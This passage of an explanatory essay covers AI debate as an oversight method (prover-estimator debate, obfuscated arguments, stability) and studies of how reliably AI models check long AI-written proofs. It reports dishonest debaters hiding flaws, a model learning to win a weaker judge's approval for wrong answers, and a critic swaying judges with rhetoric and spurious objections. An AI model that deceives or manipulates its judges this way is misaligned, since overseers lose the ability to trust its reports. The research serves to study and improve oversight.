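3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the two systems repeat the process until they reach one that a human can judge.

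In each round, the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims may be inconsistent with the probability it gave the claim before. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the inconsistency. In the last round, the estimator's earlier probability is compared with the human's verdict instead. More points are at stake in each successive round.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that one is false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover must then find a probability that is badly wrong. Because it doesn't know where the flaw is, nine times out of ten it will choose a true subclaim, where the estimator's error is only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

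The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds, and let ρ be a number that is larger for less stable arguments.

- **Completeness.** If the prover knows the right answers to the question and all the subclaims, and its argument is stable, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d + 1) points, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For any prover, some estimator can hold its average to about 1/ρ^(d + 1) times the share of questions that it answers correctly. This is true even if the prover's arguments are unstable and obfuscated.

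A prover that answers a tenth of the questions wrongly can therefore lose about a tenth of its points, which gives it a reason to be honest. But the points are few, so if ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, developers may need on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful training signal.

The soundness result is also weaker than a developer would like. The theorem bounds the computing power the estimator needs relative to the prover, but that bound grows eightfold with every extra subclaim in a round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that requires the true answers. Nobody has those answers, so developers can't run the procedure and have to hope that ordinary training will find such an estimator.

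### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if its conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities given to its subclaims. More exactly, suppose the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, where ε is small. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, no matter which errors occur together.

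Suppose a prover cites nine studies to argue that a drug works, and each of its claims about the studies has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| The prover's argument | Wrong claims needed to overturn it | ρ | Largest chance that the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight studies support the drug, and a majority is enough | 4 | 2 | 10% |
| Five studies support the drug, and a majority is enough | 1 | 5 | 25% |
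| All nine studies support the drug, and all nine are necessary | 1 | 9 | 45% |

In the first case, the worst possibility is that errors come in groups of four. There could be a 10% chance that a random four of the eight supporting studies are all wrong, which gives each study a 5% chance of being wrong. In the last case, the worst possibility is that no two errors coincide, so the nine 5% chances add up to 45%. With 1,000 necessary steps, a 0.1% chance of error in each could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is false.

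Completeness requires stability because an estimator can also lie. Suppose an honest prover gives ten subclaims, all true and all needed for the conclusion. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Its probability for each subclaim is off by only ten percentage points, but it has declared a true conclusion to be certainly false. An honest estimator gave the same probabilities for the obfuscated argument, so the scoring can't distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore chose rules under which the prover does badly in both. An honest prover can still win if it finds a stable argument for its answer.

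*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler method for the same class of problems. After the author breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true, the critic can either win immediately by showing that the argument is too unstable, or choose a subclaim to pursue. It picks the subclaim at random, giving more weight to those on which the conclusion depends more.

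Suppose the author says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If most of the papers don't support it, the author must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of exposing an error, and one who checks ten has about a 95% chance. If the author instead says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single error is enough to overturn the argument, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the critic can object that the argument is too unstable.

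This method has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate because it works on each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best policy whatever the other does. But the critic makes a weighted spot-check instead of searching for the flaw. This works because the rules exclude arguments in which a single flaw could be fatal.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. To be right 95% of the time about a conjunctive argument of 1,000 steps, the critic and the judge together must get verdicts on at least 900 of them. This bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the human gives only one verdict but the critic has to predict the human's verdict on almost every step.

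### Barnes's doubts

In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics of the method but doubted that it changed the practical outlook much. Barnes, who had led the work on obfuscated arguments, was writing a year before the correction, but her objection applies to the corrected version too. She had never thought it impossible to defeat obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that resembled one. The difficulty was to do so without also rejecting honest arguments, and the new method didn't solve the examples from the original experiments.

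Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that the problem is rare in practice, perhaps because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct in most subjects, or because people and AI systems usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The second is a method that can recognise when debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Such a method could accept the proof about prime numbers and reject the claims about ranges of possible factors, although both are unstable.

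Geoffrey Irving, one of the method's inventors, agreed, and said that later experiments had mostly been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another participant, suggested that the result might seem minor to Barnes because Barnes had already seen the problem as one of rejecting honest arguments, but thought it should matter a lot to most other people who knew about obfuscated arguments. Pfau also suggested a test in which debaters who can see a textbook argue about whether it uses one theorem to prove another, before a judge who can't see it. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that isn't the one in the book, so the honest side would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

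Other readers questioned the method's assumptions. One asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two need similar abilities and knowledge, as two copies of the same model would, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger. Another asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as finding pleasant claims more probable. Irving called this a big issue that remains open.

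Brown-Cohen and Irving offer one way to get stable arguments. If enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim, a majority vote among them can still be right when a few are wrong. But the judge must know that the evidence is independent, and the experiments with separately written programs showed that people are easily wrong about that.

### What happened when people trained the debaters

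Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried prover-estimator debate with small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters). The models debated questions about long reading passages, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. Training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

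Guan and Hou attribute their result to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and don't think model size fully explains it. Their experiment can't really separate the two explanations. Models this small are far less capable than current ones, and a model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't be used to test a theory about which parts to attack. The experiment also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and Guan and Hou say the result doesn't refute the method.

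Ordinary debate has had more success. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve contest-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. When the model trained alone, it learnt to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. When it trained against a critic, its accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. This closed about 45% of the gap between the 72.6% peak and the 77.3% achieved by training on the true answers.

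The critic won partly by rhetoric. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that it pointed out specific mistakes but also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject such a catastrophic error. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which may also have kept it from explaining subtle flaws. Because the judge ruled only on the final answer, the experiment doesn't show whether the critic can find the flawed step in an argument.

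Kenton and colleagues cite two other experiments from 2026, with mixed results for trained critics. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that also optimising the critic helped little. Wells and colleagues found that answers became more accurate while the critic learnt to sway the judge with spurious objections. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

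### Sound arguments that need every step

Stability excludes the conjunctive arguments that the problem began with. A proof of 1,000 steps, all correct and all necessary, has a ρ of 1,000. Grouping the steps doesn't help. If an author halves an argument of 1,024 steps ten times, each halving has a ρ of only 2, but together they multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when people make imprecise judgements, because a conclusion that depends on many such judgements all being right deserves suspicion. This reasoning is fair for a claim about what most studies show, but less so for a proof like Wiles's, in which every step is necessary and experts can be very sure of each one.

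They suggest that mathematical proofs and noisy evidence might need different treatment. Debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would not cover an argument that nobody can formalise but whose steps are all necessary, such as a legal case that depends on an unbroken chain of custody, a witness's honesty and the meaning of a contract. If the argument is short enough, its author can write out every step for a critic to read. If it is too long for that and no independent evidence supports the conclusion, none of these methods lets an honest author prove it to a judge. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments of this kind.

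## How well long AI-written arguments are judged today

People who need to judge a long AI-written argument increasingly ask another AI model to read all of it. Reading every step avoids the risk that a flaw lies in a step nobody sampled, and using a model costs far less than hiring an expert. In the *Hard2Verify* project, experts spent about two and a half hours on each solution, and the solutions averaged only nine steps. At that rate, a 200-step proof would take about 55 hours. But a model can still approve a bad step or object to a sound one, and several research groups have measured how often this happens.

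### Grading every step of 200 solutions

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, most of which asked for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions divided into steps. The researchers discarded unsuitable solutions, which left 200 with a total of 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step, and each solution then went through three rounds of review.

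The annotators judged 1,080 steps sound and 780 bad. They counted a step as bad if it relied on an earlier error, even when its own reasoning was valid. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were sound throughout.

Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 AI models to label the same steps. A solution counted as accepted if the model passed every step. These are the results for four of the models.

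| Model | Sound steps passed | Bad steps caught | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 81% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 98% | 20% |

The weaker models passed nearly everything. Their high scores on sound steps mean little, because a program that always answered "correct" would score 100%.

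GPT-5 rejected 94% of flawed solutions. This was easier than it sounds because flawed solutions had about five bad steps on average, and marking any step as wrong, even a sound one, was enough to reject the solution. The published averages imply that the first step GPT-5 marked as wrong was the first real error in only about 68% of flawed solutions. In the other solutions it rejected, it either marked a sound step as wrong first or missed the first error and caught a later one.

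### One flaw in 200 steps

These rates give a rough idea of what would happen with a much longer proof. Suppose a checker with GPT-5's step-level rates reads a 200-step proof and accepts it only if every step passes. Suppose also that its mistakes on different steps are independent.

The checker accepts a sound 200-step proof with probability 0.9435²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 110,000. To accept a proof with one flawed step, it must miss the flaw and pass the other 199 steps, which has a probability of 0.2128 × 0.9435¹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 500,000. This rate is low only because the checker rejects almost every proof of this length, sound or not. To accept 90% of sound 200-step proofs, it could object to only about one sound step in 1,900.

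A person could examine each objection and dismiss the false ones, of which there would be about 11 in a sound proof. If the person always judged the objections correctly, every sound proof would pass, and a proof with one flaw would pass 21% of the time. A reader who initially thought the proof was 50% likely to have a flaw would still think a flaw about 18% likely after the proof passed. This may be too optimistic, because the 79% catch rate includes steps that inherited an error from earlier steps, and the original error may be harder to recognise.

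The independence assumption is clearly wrong, at least for false alarms. If they were independent, GPT-5 would have accepted only about 58% of sound solutions of average length, but it accepted 86%. Its false alarms seem to cluster in certain solutions. A less pessimistic assumption is that a 200-step proof behaves like a series of independent nine-step solutions, each with an 86% chance of passing. The checker would then accept about 4% of sound proofs. The true figure could be higher still, but these competition solutions are too short to determine it.

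### Claims proved only in part

Pandit and colleagues also looked at solutions on which Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model, disagreed with the annotators. They found that the model tended to accept claims that were only partly proved.

In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical but showed only that they were equal for one input. Different polynomials can be equal for one input, as x² and 2x − 1 are when x is 1. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning this gap.

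In another, Claude Sonnet 4 had to handle several cases, depending on the value of a real number α, but it covered only one, using a theorem about how the multiples of a number are distributed. The annotators pointed out a case it had ignored and thought it had not properly justified its use of the theorem. Seed-OSS-36B approved this step too.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe two habits that help explain such mistakes. Sometimes the model checking a proof repeated the author's bad reasoning as though verifying it. At other times it supplied a missing justification itself and then credited the author with it. A human expert may do the same. One of the paper's remedies uses the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed substantial repair.

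### Larger models and harder proofs

Naik and colleagues studied whether checking proofs requires the largest models. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three collections of AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the solutions. Each model judged every solution three times under each of three sets of instructions, without seeing a correct solution.

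Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. Random guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, one of the smaller models, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also more likely to change their verdict when judging the same proof again. As in other studies of AI graders, the instructions mattered a great deal. The strictest of the three sets lowered GPT-5.2's score by as much as 27 points.

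Checking an argument is easier with a correct solution to compare it with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, with such a solution, cheap models gave pass-or-fail verdicts as accurately as the strongest ones. This is useful for marking exams but not for checking answers to open problems, which have no known correct solution.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well newer models judge 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts with doctoral training in mathematics had analysed each proof and marked any fatal flaws. An AI grader compared the models' explanations with this analysis to check whether the models had rejected flawed proofs for the right reason.

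| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

If half of such proofs were flawed, about 25% of those GPT-5.5 accepted would still be flawed, as would 39% of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepted.

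The proofs were harder, so these figures don't show a decline since GPT-5. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an AI checker gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly, and left out those that were easy to judge. A typical batch of proofs would probably produce better scores. Stronger models have also appeared since July.

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs. About two-thirds of these contained a reasoning error, such as a false claim or an unjustified leap, and most of the others were incomplete or had some other structural fault. GPT-5.5 rarely made structural errors in its own proofs, but it often overlooked them in other proofs.

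Human graders are imperfect too. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7 (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*). The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

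### Reading the same proof again

If a checker missed a flaw 40% of the time and its readings were independent, eight readings would all miss it less than 0.1% of the time. In practice, repeated readings help much less than this.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared eight votes from an AI checker with human judgements on 600 items from six fields of mathematics. The human annotators still found substantive errors in 7.5% of the items that passed all eight votes, and in 30% of those that passed seven.

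In other studies, repeated readings added little. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote among up to 16 quick readings by a small model, and it was hardly more accurate than one reading. Letting the model reason for longer helped much more. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, GPT-5.5 repeatedly reread research-level proofs in their original form and found almost no errors that it had missed the first time.

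Models are particularly predictable when they judge their own work. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which tests AI systems on research problems in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro's votes were unanimous in 93.4% of the cases where it accepted its own proof. Such votes can't do much to separate its good proofs from its bad ones. Critiques from other models were more informative, ranking a random correct proof above a random incorrect one between 85% and 90% of the time.

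Changing the instructions also makes readings more varied. Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to write 12 sets of instructions, each telling the checker, GPT-OSS-120B, to look for different problems, such as false lemmas, missing cases or conclusions that don't follow. The checker found 137 of 140 known errors using all 12 sets, compared with 108 using the strictest set alone. The count is not fully reliable, because another AI model had identified all 140 errors with the help of correct solutions, and people had checked only 15 of its descriptions.

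Instructions written to find errors also cause false alarms, and some of the 12 instructions led the model to reject more than a third of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore chose a milder combination for their final system, which accepts a proof if the model approves it in at least eight of 12 readings. On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

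### Training a checker on audited labels

Developers can also train a model to check proofs, but the training requires thousands of proofs labelled correct or incorrect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*ProofVerifier*, 2026) estimated that labelling about 20,000 proofs by hand would take at least 1,200 hours. They instead had AI models produce the labels and spot-checked them, which took less than 100 hours of human work.

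Three AI models judged each proof a total of five times, and the researchers kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. They sorted the proofs into groups by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the method it used. People then checked a small sample from each group in three rounds. The researchers discarded the entire group if agreement with the AI labels fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. Of 30 groups, 18 passed, and their labels agreed with human judgement 94.3% of the time on average.

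Spot-checking suits this task because a few wrong labels in 20,000 do little harm. The trained checker could also learn to accept a certain kind of flaw if the models that labelled its examples missed that flaw in all five verdicts.

Yang and colleagues tested the checker on 238 proofs, each labelled by two people. Its largest version judged 82.4% correctly, compared with 72.5% for the same model before training. A smaller version judged 76.8% correctly, but its results for different kinds of error imply that it rejected only about 57% of the flawed proofs. On ProofBench, a separate collection of proofs, the largest version judged 69.4% correctly.

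### Saving the time of human reviewers

An unreliable checker can still be useful if people review what it accepts, and Nie and colleagues designed theirs to be used this way. They reasoned that a specific suspected error is easier to judge than a whole proof. One part of the system looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller pieces of it. Another part judges each suspected error several times, and the system rejects the solution if enough of these judgments confirm that the error is fatal.

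The system was set to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare. After further training, it rejected 62% of invalid AI-written solutions to research problems, compared with 36% when the same model voted on each solution as a whole.

Suppose only one in 100 AI-written solutions is valid. Without a checker, experts would have to read 100 solutions for every valid one they found. By Nie and colleagues' formula, that number falls to about 68 with simple voting and about 40 with the new system. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions they tested. However, they deliberately used models much weaker than the best available.

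Even 40 readings per valid solution is a lot of work, and an expert who accepts the checker's verdict without reading the proof provides no second judgement.

### How mathematicians accepted AI results in 2026

AI has solved some famous problems in the past year. In May 2026 it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which has important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Many experts read results like these, but far fewer read most AI-written proofs, so less famous cases better show how mathematicians usually check them.

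In one such case, Nie and colleagues combined their checker with a system that solves mathematical problems. The combination produced proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that links different quantities in number theory. The checker judged attempts throughout and passed the final proofs, which human experts then confirmed. Nobody used Lean or any other formal proof checker, so confidence in these results depends on the experts' reading. By October, one of the proofs had been rewritten and submitted to a journal.

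Nie and colleagues' checker also found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers had missed the mistake, and so had twelve rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. This is only one case, and the checker's own developers reported it, but it involves much newer models than the tests above and suggests that even these can repeatedly miss the same mistake.

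OpenAI's internal models had also overlooked the mistakes that the same system found in 11 of the company's preprints. In each case, a different method of checking found errors that earlier readers had missed.

Lean, a formal proof checker, verified every step of the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In other cases, the Lean code may cover only part of a paper. It may also not match the written proof, as critics found with the Navier–Stokes result. So a reader needs to know which statements a computer checked and who read the rest.

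### Asking authors to explain their proofs

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers responded with experimental rules for 2027. Each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

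A video mainly tests whether an author understands the argument. This could expose a flaw, because an author who can't explain a step may discover that it is wrong. But a clear explanation doesn't show that a proof is correct. Kempe could no doubt have explained his colour swaps clearly, and Voevodsky understood his false theorem well enough to defend it for years. A recorded talk is also less useful than a live one, because viewers can't interrupt with the kind of question that exposed the error in Wiles's proof.

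The rules may do more to limit the number of papers and make authors take responsibility for them. Even so, the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in previous editions. If the number of reviewers doesn't grow as fast, each paper will get less human attention.

### Research proposals that no program can check

AI checkers are most likely to succeed in mathematics, where experts mostly agree and developers can collect thousands of labelled proofs. Many important arguments lack these advantages. For example, someone who proposes a research project must argue that its question matters, that its method can answer the question, and that the project is a better use of time than the alternatives, and nobody can translate most of this into a formal language like Lean.

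In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. The model has to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

With so few pairs, luck could explain much of the best model's lead over guessing. Random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November. Two scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. A score slightly below 50% could also be bad luck, but the rerun gives no sign that better performance in mathematics has carried over to judging research proposals.

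The 77% figure is an estimate of how often people match the experts' labels, not of how often the experts are right. A proposal that experts reject may turn out to be the better one, but researchers can seldom find out, because they would have to carry out both projects. Without reliable labels, it is also hard to train a better checker. In the final round of their audit, Yang and colleagues discarded any group of proofs whose labels agreed with human judgement less than 90% of the time, a standard that labels for research proposals would fail if they matched human judgement only 77% of the time.

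TASTE has a model choose between two whole proposals, so it doesn't measure how well the model can find one bad step in a long policy analysis or safety case. A model might be poor at choosing between research projects but good at noticing that an author has misquoted a source. Hard2Verify contains 1,860 steps that experts have labelled sound or bad, but there is no equivalent for policy analyses or safety cases. Building one would be difficult, because the experts would first have to agree on what counts as a bad step.
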